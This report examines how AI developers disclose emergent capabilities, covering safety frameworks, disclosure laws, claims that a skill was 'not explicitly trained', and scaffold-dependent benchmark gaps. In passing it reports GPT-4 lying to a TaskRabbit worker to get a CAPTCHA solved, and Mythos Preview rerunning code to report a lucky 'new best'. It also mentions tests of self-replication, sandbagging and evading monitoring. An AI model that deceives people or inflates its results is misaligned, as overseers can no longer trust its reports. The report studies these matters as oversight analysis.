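Anthropic also acknowledges in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that sudden emergence could undermine its analysis. The report's list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

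Cybersecurity is one of the three tracked categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches Critical when it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards during development as well.

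In cybersecurity, for example, a model counts as High if it can automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. It counts as Critical if it can use tools to develop working exploits, without human help, for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems.

To become a tracked category, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

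- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
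- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

A new, unexpected capability will often fail the second criterion, because nobody has built a test for it. It may also fail the first, because working out how a new skill could lead to mass harm takes time. The criteria make sense for deciding where to spend months of expert testing, but they favor dangers that people already understand.

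OpenAI can place other capabilities in research categories, for which it develops threat models and tests and shares summaries of its findings "where feasible". The five research categories are acting autonomously over long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. They have no High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI dropped persuasion from this version of the framework because the risks did not fit its criteria, and moved it to its rules on model behavior and product use.

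Some provisions cover unexpected capabilities. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and it also tests smaller updates and distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones) if their capabilities have increased unexpectedly. It tests agents that it uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier. It also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

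For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations for each tracked category, its reasons for deploying the model, and any other information about capabilities that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". Only the last item could cover a capability outside the tracked categories. It would cover a capability that nearly stopped a release, but not one that OpenAI noticed and decided didn't matter. The promise is also hard to apply to a model that OpenAI withholds entirely, because there is no decision to deploy.

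On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI had defined the threshold for this listed category 16 months earlier, so readers could compare the announcement with an existing definition. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for judging Mythos Preview's exploits, and the company decided case by case what to do about them.

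OpenAI may soon change these rules. It wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. The GPT-6.2 card, published in November, still uses the same three tracked categories.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

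Google's framework also uses a list of capabilities. The third version, from September 2025, has critical capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation, and for machine learning research. Its approach to models that might resist human control is more exploratory.

Google sets the alert thresholds for its early-warning tests below the critical levels. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google has to look more closely and prepare, though the model may not have reached the critical level. The gap is meant to allow for progress between rounds of tests.

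That gap works only if capabilities grow fairly smoothly. On a long task, a modest gain at each step can sharply raise the success rate, so a model could pass both levels between two rounds of testing. Anthropic's first policy put a number on such a margin, requiring a buffer equivalent to a sixfold scale-up between the tested model and the threshold. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because, it said, the science of evaluation could not yet support confident predictions of how large the buffer should be. It considered the risk small at the time because capabilities were improving relatively smoothly with scale.

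A skill outside Google's listed domains has no critical level and so no alert threshold. Google can add domains when it revises the framework, but a new domain helps more with the next model than with the one that showed the unexpected skill.

### What the law requires as of December 2026

Until 2025, a developer that broke its own reporting policy mainly risked its reputation. Developers now have legal duties too, but these don't all apply to the same companies, and some don't lead to a public document.

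The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must comply with the rules, and can show that they do by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A developer that follows the Code writes a "model report" for each model with systemic risk and gives it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

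California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report with each new model, and may use a system card for this. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, and must publish and follow a safety framework. This makes parts of a voluntary policy legally binding.

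New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to be close to California's law. The main differences are that New York sets shorter deadlines for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services.

| | EU model report | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
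| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What | The model's capabilities, the risks the developer identified, its tests and safeguards, and why it considers the risk acceptable | Basic facts about the model; from large developers, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Largely as in California |
| When | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with a short extension in some cases | Before or at deployment | Largely as in California |
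| To whom | The AI Office; a public summary where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The public | The public and the new state office |
| Updates | When the case for acceptable risk weakens materially; usually at least every six months for the developer's most capable models | New report for a substantially modified model | Largely as in California |
| Internal use | No model report while a model stays off the market | Summaries of internal-use risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months | Largely as in California |
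| Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring developers to look for emergent capabilities. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and their testing must include open-ended searches for unexpected behavior and emergent properties. In the model report, they describe in general terms how the model's capabilities and training differ from those of their earlier models, which is relevant to emergence both as a surprise and as a side effect of training.

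Developers send this information to the AI Office and have to publish it only as far as is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also shorten the public version to protect trade secrets and safeguards. An unlisted capability could therefore appear in the EU model report but not in the system card.

California's law leads to more publication but covers a narrower set of dangers. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers can leave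 a dangerous skill that fits none of these out of the summaries, even if it is surprising. Mythos Preview's exploits fit only partly, since a person who asks for an exploit and then launches the attack is arguably providing the human oversight.

The thresholds based on computation leave another gap. California's law doesn't apply to a developer that reaches the same capabilities with fewer than 10^26 operations and has never trained a larger model. Computation appeals to lawmakers because it is easy to count before anyone has tested a model, but a threshold based on it can miss a model that is unexpectedly capable for the amount of computation used to train it.

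Incident reports can catch some of what risk assessments miss. California requires a developer to notify the Office of Emergency Services if a model deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The requirement applies even if no test for that particular deception existed beforehand. But the rule mostly covers behavior, so a capability that nobody has used yet, or that the model shows only when a user asks for it, will not trigger it.

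The laws have probably already shaped what the cards contain. Anthropic lists cyber, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the main areas in which outside groups tested Mythos Preview. These are the four risks in the EU Code, and Google's Gemini 4 report covers the same four. Anthropic also has a "Frontier Compliance Framework", separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines catastrophic risk with almost the same figures as California's law. So Anthropic had legal reasons to test for cyber risk, even though none of the four thresholds in its scaling policy covers it.

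### Fixed lists and open-ended search

The main advantage of a list is that it lets outsiders see when something is missing. Readers would notice if OpenAI published a card with no cybersecurity results, because OpenAI promises them in its framework, but they couldn't notice the absence of a capability they had never heard of. A list also lets a developer set a threshold before it knows the results, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. Finally, a list narrows what a developer has to test. Good tests are expensive and slow, so a developer can't run one for every skill it can imagine. A trial of whether a model helps people plan laboratory work, for example, needs recruits, experts to grade them and weeks of time.

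Mythos Preview's exploits are a weaker argument against lists than they may seem, because offensive cyber skills were not new in April 2026. OpenAI had tracked them for years, and the EU Code included them. They were missing from Anthropic's list of thresholds, but a company can easily fix that kind of omission by comparing its list with those of its competitors.

Dangers that nobody has listed are harder to catch, and only some form of open-ended search can help find them. EUREKA-Bench, the test in the GPT-6.2 card that has the model devise new computational methods in biology, is a partial example because it doesn't start from a known dangerous task.

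OpenAI helpfully scores accuracy and novelty separately. An accurate method that isn't novel shows that the model can apply known techniques well, which ordinary tests also measure. A novel method that doesn't work may be nonsense. If the methods are both novel and accurate, the model can probably do things in this field that the threat modelers did not consider. The test measures an ability that contributes to these unforeseen capabilities, but it doesn't identify them. OpenAI also chose the field and the problems, so the test would miss a surprising skill in chemistry or persuasion.

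Anthropic set similar limits when it gave outside partners an early snapshot of Mythos Preview. The partners could test it as they saw fit, but the subject was AI research. Such limits are hard to avoid because testers need some idea of what they are looking for and enough expertise to recognize it.

Open-ended search has weaknesses of its own. Finding nothing means little unless readers know how hard the testers looked. There is usually no threshold, so a worrying discovery doesn't commit the developer to anything. A developer that would rather not find something can also search less. A duty to search is therefore easier to check if the developer must state who tested the model, for how long, with which tools and on which snapshot, even when the testers found nothing unexpected.

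A card that describes a new way for a model to cause harm may also help someone do it, and the risk is greatest when defenders haven't prepared for the capability. To reduce this problem, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers report safety-critical information to selected groups in government, industry and civil society. What each group received would depend on its role. The reports would cover how developers build and deploy their systems, the risks they find and the measures they take against them. The scheme could start as voluntary and later become law.

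Under such a scheme, a security agency could get the full details of an unexpected capability while the public card described it in outline. The EU's model reports and California's internal-use summaries already give officials some information that the public doesn't see. But neither does much to share information among developers, the part of the proposal that may matter most for emergent capabilities. A skill that appears in one company's model without special training is likely to appear in other models of similar strength. An early warning would let other developers test for the skill before their next release, and once they had a test, they could add the skill to their lists.

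Under this scheme, someone inside the company still has to notice the capability and judge it critical to safety before any recipient can learn about it. Readers who see only the public card would also have to trust that the fuller report exists and that the officials who received it understood it.

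## Developers' statements that a capability was not trained for

When a developer reports an unexpected capability, it sometimes says that it did not train the model for it. Outsiders can rarely check such a claim, because usually only the developer knows what the training included. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic have all made such claims, with very different amounts of evidence.

### GPT-4: feared behaviors and untrained exams

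In the system card included in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote that new capabilities often emerge in more powerful models. The section on "risky emergent behaviors" lists the ones that worried OpenAI most: making long-term plans and acting on them, gathering power and resources, and becoming more "agentic". OpenAI used "agentic" to describe models that might accomplish goals that nobody had concretely specified and that had not appeared in training.

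OpenAI presented these as dangers to test for, and ARC did some of the testing. The tasks ARC gave GPT-4 included running a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources, but this finding was preliminary. ARC did not have the final version, which could take in more text and solved some problems better. It also could not fine-tune the model, and a little training might bring out an ability that a model lacks when nobody has trained it for the task. OpenAI concluded that a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

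In one of ARC's tasks, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), citing ARC's fuller account, adds that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and suggested hiring a worker. The plan therefore came from the researchers, though the model apparently made up the excuse. Someone who read only the card could easily have credited the model with both.

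In the same document, OpenAI gave much better evidence for a simpler claim, that it had done no specific training for the exams it used to test GPT-4. These included a simulated bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers. To check whether exam questions appeared in the pre-training data, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each question and searched for matches. It then rescored each exam without the matching questions and reported the lower of the two scores. None of the bar exam questions matched. On the LSAT, a law school admission test, 39% did, but GPT-4's score rose from 163 to 169 without them.

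OpenAI also compared two versions of the model on the multiple-choice questions. The base model, trained only to predict the next token of text, averaged 73.7%. The finished model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback to favor answers that people prefer, averaged 74.0%. The ability therefore came almost entirely from pre-training.

The search had limits, some of which OpenAI acknowledged. It could miss slightly reworded questions, and it did not cover the data used after pre-training. It also looked only for copies of the questions, so a bar exam textbook in the training data would not have counted. "No specific training" means that OpenAI did not train the model specifically for the exams, but the training data may still have included a lot of exam preparation material.

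The search also turned up parts of BIG-Bench that had got into the training data by accident, and OpenAI dropped that test from its results. A developer can sincerely but wrongly believe that it did not train on something. OpenAI had deliberately added practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks to the pre-training data. GPT-4 then scored 92% on one of them, a set of grade-school word problems, and OpenAI advised readers to treat this result as something between general ability and tuning for the test.

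### DeepSeek-R1 and the word "wait"

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a behavior that seemed to arise during training without anyone teaching it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, would stop partway through a problem and reconsider its steps. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". DeepSeek wrote that it had simply provided the right incentives "rather than explicitly teaching the model how to solve a problem".

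Other researchers soon looked at what the model could do before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 math problems and found that it already reflected on its work, using words such as "wait" and "aha". R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it reflected. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models reasoning that led to a wrong answer and measured whether they could still solve the task. This ability appeared consistently during pre-training. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) likewise concluded that self-reflection develops in pre-training, not only through reinforcement learning.

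Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" itself through the training histories of open models. They examined 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a set of 500 math problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote the word only four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. (The base model's score was low partly because of the prompt format.)

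The most informative case is OLMo-3, because its developers released snapshots from every stage of training. Through pre-training, the model used "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate reached 4.03 after mid-training, for which the developers had added examples of step-by-step thinking. Reinforcement learning then raised it from about 5 to about 13. So reinforcement learning can amplify a behavior that the model learned from earlier training data, which would also fit the sudden rise that DeepSeek saw.

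Kou and colleagues point out that their comparisons show at which stage of training the word "wait" appeared, but not which examples produced it. They also tracked the word more than an ability, and the large accuracy gains without "wait" show that the two can be only loosely connected. One model began producing the word during reinforcement learning, though its base model may already have been trained on reasoning examples.

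DeepSeek's statement is still accurate for the training stage it described, because the company rewarded results and did not write examples of reflection for the model to copy. But it overstated how much that stage contributed to a behavior the base model already had. A statement about where a capability came from can be accurate for one stage and still mislead readers about training as a whole.

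### What Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues, like DeepSeek, used the word "explicitly": "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The statement appears in their technical post but not in the system card's introduction, account of the release decision or cyber section, although all three discuss the model's cyber skills.

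Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train the model for its exploit skills, which they attribute to improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Checking these claims would require knowing what Anthropic trained the model on and having evidence that those improvements caused the exploit skills to improve. The post has no experiment on either point, only the argument that the improvements that make the model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them.

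The argument is plausible, especially for finding flaws. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When another computer reported which data it had received, OpenBSD checked that the end of the reported range was valid but didn't check the start. This was usually harmless, but a start value about two billion away from the valid range would overflow the arithmetic and pass two tests that no number should pass together. OpenBSD would then delete the only entry in a list, try to add another after it, and crash. To find this, the model had to read code closely and reason about edge cases, much as a programmer does when debugging.

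Writing exploits takes more specialized knowledge. To attack another operating system, FreeBSD, Mythos Preview used return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together fragments of code already in memory. Security researchers have written about this technique for many years, and the model almost certainly learned it from their work, since reinventing it would be far more surprising than what Anthropic reported.

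"Explicitly" therefore matters a lot in the statement. It could be true in any of these situations:

- The pre-training text included exploit write-ups, vulnerability databases and attack tools, as almost any large collection of web pages and code does.
- Anthropic trained the model to fix security bugs, which involves locating them and often triggering them.
- Security puzzles were among the many programming tasks used in reinforcement learning, but nobody chose them in order to produce exploits.

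Readers can't tell from the statement which of these apply. The newly found flaws don't resolve the question either, since the model could have practiced on old ones. The "wait" results also suggest that pre-training may have taught the model about exploits, and that later training on general programming may have made it much better at using that knowledge. If so, Anthropic's account would be broadly right, but the security material would still have been necessary.

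The qualifier is also easy to omit. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* stated that Anthropic did not train the model "on security-related tasks", which is a stronger claim than Carlini and colleagues made.

### A model that OpenAI trained to find vulnerabilities

Two months earlier, OpenAI had made the opposite kind of statement in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), describing its new coding model as "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". It was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

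OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, doesn't repeat the statement and has no section on training data, but it describes some of the model's other training quite precisely. Earlier coding models tended to overwrite changes that a user made while the model was working. So during reinforcement learning, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. A system card can evidently include this much detail about training, at least when the training fixed a safety problem.

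One might expect direct training to produce a visible jump. Irregular, a security lab that tests AI models, scored GPT-5.3-Codex on three sets of challenges, and OpenAI printed the results in the card:

| Challenge set | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Network attack simulation | 86% | 68% | 100% |
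| Evasion of defenses | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The new model came last on the set closest to what OpenAI had trained it for. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls it "materially similar" to the two older models, though the results are not fully comparable because Irregular did not use the same scaffold throughout. The new model did better on OpenAI's own simulated networks, where it completed 80% of the attack scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. On a test of flaws in web applications, the new model scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%.

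The model with direct training gained little on Irregular's vulnerability tests, while Mythos Preview, by Anthropic's account, improved greatly over its predecessor without explicit training. The size of a gain is evidently a poor guide to whether the developer trained for the skill, since a skill may improve a lot through training aimed at something else.

### What the cards disclose about training

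The Mythos Preview card covers training data and process in less than a page. Anthropic lists publicly available web content, datasets from both public and private sources, and synthetic data that other models produced. The card also mentions deduplication and data classification, and explains how Anthropic's web crawler treats sites whose operators don't want them crawled. After pre-training, the model went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to make it an assistant that follows Anthropic's stated values. This account doesn't give the amount of data or the share that was code or security material, and it doesn't list the tasks used in reinforcement learning.

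Later cards seem to follow the same pattern. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic covers training data and the training process, and begins a section on crowd workers, all on a single page. OpenAI begins the training section of its GPT-5.4 Thinking card by saying that the model, like its other models, was trained on "diverse datasets". The terms "public information" and "diverse datasets" both rule out few kinds of training data.

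OpenAI was more specific in the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025. It wrote that it had "natively trained" the model to keep working on a task that exceeds the amount of text the model can hold at once. It also named kinds of programming work it had trained the model on, including proposing changes to a code base, reviewing code and building website interfaces. None of the tasks it named is about security, but they were only examples, so the training may still have included security tasks.

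Competition is one of the two main reasons developers say so little. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape" and safety for withholding the model's size, training data, training method and the computing power used. Anthropic faced the same problem in the Mythos Preview card when it argued that human researchers, not AI assistance, were responsible for the model's unusually large general gains. It called its interviews with the people involved its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details were "research-sensitive". It gave outside reviewers more information.

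Developers also have a reason not to disclose exactly which data and tasks made a model good at exploits, because that information would help others build a model for attacks.

Both are good reasons to keep a training method secret, but much weaker reasons for not saying whether a certain kind of training took place. OpenAI disclosed in less than a sentence that it had directly trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities, and no competitor could have copied its method from that. Developers also benefit from calling a dangerous skill a side effect, because this makes the general model look stronger and the company look less responsible for the danger. There is no sign that this incentive influenced Anthropic's wording, but it is another reason for readers to want evidence.

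### Evidence that would support the claim

Anthropic, or any developer in its position, could publish several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A list of the tasks used after pre-training | Whether any task rewarded finding or exploiting flaws | A task labeled "bug fixing" can also teach exploitation |
| A search of the training data | How much security material the model saw, and whether the share had grown since the previous model | Finding the material doesn't show that it mattered |
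| Exploit scores for successive snapshots | When the skill appeared, and whether it rose along with coding scores | Early snapshots are hard to test fairly |
| Training runs without security material | Whether the skill appears anyway | High cost, and the material is hard to remove completely |

OpenAI's search for exam questions could rely on matching strings of text, which finds copies, but a search for exploit training would have to sort documents and tasks by topic. The most useful figure would probably be the change in the share of security material from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 was presumably trained on plenty of security writing too, so the presence of such writing alone can't explain why Mythos Preview did so much better. Anthropic's explanation would look stronger if the share had stayed about the same, and doubtful if it had grown tenfold.

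Scores from snapshots taken during training would give further evidence. If exploit scores stayed near zero through pre-training, then rose in step with ordinary programming scores while Anthropic was training the model on ordinary programming, that would fit the side-effect account well. A jump during a stage that included security tasks would count against it. However, base models follow instructions poorly, so a low early score might only reflect weak elicitation. For this reason, OpenAI limited its comparison of GPT-4's base and finished versions to multiple-choice questions.

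Removing the security material and training again would be the strongest test, because it changes the suspected cause directly. Nobody is likely to repeat a whole frontier training run for this. A developer could run the test on smaller models, but it would miss skills that only large models have. Another option, which takes less compute than a full run, is to start from the snapshot at the end of pre-training and repeat only the later training, without the security tasks. This would show whether those tasks were needed, but not whether exploit write-ups in the pre-training data were. Ordinary code is also full of security fixes, and no filter would catch them all.

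Anthropic probably has much of this information already. It saves snapshots throughout training, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the Mythos Preview card, has sections on evaluating the training environments and monitoring the training data. Anthropic did this work to assess the risk of misalignment, but a similar review could count the tasks that reward exploiting a flaw.

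A developer could let outside reviewers check, in confidence, details that are too sensitive to publish, as Anthropic did for the research behind Mythos Preview's general gains. Carlini and colleagues could not yet describe most of the flaws they had found, so they published cryptographic hashes of some of their reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and anyone who later gets the document can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed. A developer could do the same with its list of training tasks and release the list once it is no longer sensitive. This would prove that the developer had not altered the list after publishing the hash, but not that the list was complete.

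### Why the origin matters

If exploit skills are a side effect of general ability, any company whose models approach Mythos Preview in coding and reasoning would need to test for them, even if it had never trained its models on security tasks. The company also couldn't easily remove these skills without making the model worse at programming, so it would have to rely on safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access.

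Developers have more choice over a skill that comes from dedicated training. They could leave that training out, or do it only for a version meant for defenders, and rivals might not acquire the skill until they trained for it themselves. Later training can sometimes remove what earlier training added. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write "wait", and their reinforcement learning then erased the habit. A skill that depends on a general understanding of code would probably be much harder to erase.

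The abilities of rival models are some evidence of a capability's origin, but they are not conclusive. In June 2026, Epoch AI noted that some people had described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This would be expected if exploit skills come with general ability. But OpenAI had said in February that it was directly training a model to find vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.5 may have benefited from similar training. Stronger evidence would be an equally capable model whose developer had published its training tasks and could show that none involved security.

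## Comparisons with the previous model

Developers seldom disclose enough about training to show where a capability came from, but they nearly always publish the new model's score alongside an older model's score on the same test. Most claims of a sudden jump are based on a large gap between the two scores. Such a gap suggests that something changed, but it doesn't show why. Its size also depends on how the test was run, including the scaffold the testers used and how much time they allowed.

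### How large the Mythos Preview gap was

Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox 147. Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits, while Opus 4.6 produced two. In another 29 attempts, Mythos Preview gained partial control of the program.

The Mythos Preview card describes a formal test that Anthropic developed from this experiment. The model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Anthropic ran five trials from each group, 250 in all. To succeed, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. The 181 successes presumably come from these 250 trials, which would make the success rate 72%.

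Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 runs and Opus 4.6 in two, but almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash it started from. Anthropic therefore ran a second version of the test without those flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better. Overall, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and not reliably. The 181-to-2 gap mostly reflects how reliably the new model could repeat a success.

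Another older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better once the two most promising flaws were gone. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet had recognized those flaws as the best candidates but failed to exploit them, and that it explored more widely when they were missing. If so, Sonnet's score with the flaws present understated its ability.

The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which confines a web page's code, and other defenses. These defenses were missing for every model, so their absence doesn't make the comparison unfair, but succeeding in the test is easier than breaking into Firefox as people use it.

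The second comparison, on OSS-Fuzz, is more informative because it measures partial success. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where OSS-Fuzz feeds data into a program. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next.

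| Worst crash in a run | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1 (basic crash) | 150 to 175 | 595 in tiers 1 and 2 together |
| Tier 2 | About 100 | (included above) |
| Tier 3 | 1 | A handful in tiers 3 and 4 together |
| Tier 4 | 0 | (included above) |
| Tier 5 (complete control) | 0 | 10 |

In the two lowest tiers, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes as each older model. In the highest tier, the count rose from zero to ten. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally good at reaching this tier, the chance that Mythos Preview would produce all ten would be about one in a thousand, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Still, the success rate was only 0.14%, or ten in 7,000. When success requires many steps in a row, one would also expect a moderate gain in the early stages and a dramatic one at the end.

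### Three gaps that depend on the setup

One of Anthropic's AI research tasks asks a model to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 made the program 190 times faster and Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster. This doesn't necessarily mean that ability doubled, because Opus 4.6 reached 427 times with an experimental scaffold, 7% more than Mythos Preview did with the standard one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with forty, so changing the scaffold took Opus 4.6 from just below the eight-hour threshold to far above the forty-hour one.

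The kernel score is also the best speedup achieved, so repeated attempts and luck can raise it. In everyday work at Anthropic, Mythos Preview once ran about 160 extra experiments on a similar task, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a "new best" although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58.

CyberGym, a test developed outside Anthropic, has 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a general description of it. The Mythos Preview card reports scores of 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 the following week, it revised the Opus 4.6 score from 66.6% to 73.8% because it had changed the scaffold's settings to draw out more of the model's cyber ability. The revision narrowed the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview from 16 points to 9.

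With 1,507 tasks, chance would typically move a score by only about one point, so the settings made much more difference than chance could have. But 9 points may be an underestimate, because the footnote with the correction doesn't mention a new run of Mythos Preview, which might also have gained from better settings.

The third case is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from ARC Prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had saturated the test with a score of 99.9%, which it achieved using OpenAI's own scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the score as 62.7% with its standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's later results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's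 models.

| Test | Older model, first setup | Newer model, first setup | Older model, second setup | Newer model, second setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel task (Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview) | 190× | 399× | 427× | – |
| CyberGym (Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview) | 66.6% | 83% | 73.8% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.7% | 70.3% | 99.9% | 100% |

Only the ARC-AGI-3 row is complete, so readers can use it to measure the effects of both the model and the scaffold. The newer model scored 7.6 points higher than the older one with the standard scaffold and 0.1 points higher with OpenAI's. Switching to OpenAI's scaffold added 37 points for the older model and 30 for the newer one. Comparing the older model's score on the standard scaffold with the newer model's score on OpenAI's would show a 37-point gain, nearly all of it due to the scaffold.

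Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes GPT-6 Astra's score to the scaffold, or harness. That goes too far, since a scaffold can't solve anything without a capable model inside it. Separating the contributions of model and scaffold would require running a much weaker model in OpenAI's scaffold and comparing the scores.

Developers can test both models with the same scaffold or give each model its best one, and neither setup is clearly right. Using the same scaffold makes the comparison cleaner, but it may suit one model better. Giving each model its best scaffold shows more of what it can do, which matters for safety because attackers will look for the best scaffold too. But then the gap between the models partly reflects how hard the developer worked on each scaffold, and developers usually work hardest on the one for the model they are about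 to release.

### When a test has no room left

Anthropic's earlier system cards used a suite of AI research tasks to rule out that a model could dramatically speed up such research. Mythos Preview beat the top human thresholds on every task, as had the models just before it. Anthropic concluded that the suite "no longer provides evidence" that a model falls short of dangerous ability, and reported the scores only for comparison with older models.

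Some of those scores could still rise. On a task that measures how much a model can speed up the training of a language model, Opus 4.6 averaged a 34-fold speedup and Mythos Preview a 52-fold speedup. Anthropic equates a fourfold speedup with four to eight hours of human work. On a task to build a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, the pass rate rose from 66% to 77%, still below the 90% that Anthropic equates with forty hours. The suite could therefore still be used to rank models after it could no longer be used to rule anything out. Tasks with a maximum score were no longer useful for either purpose, and Anthropic no longer reported them because they didn't separate recent models.

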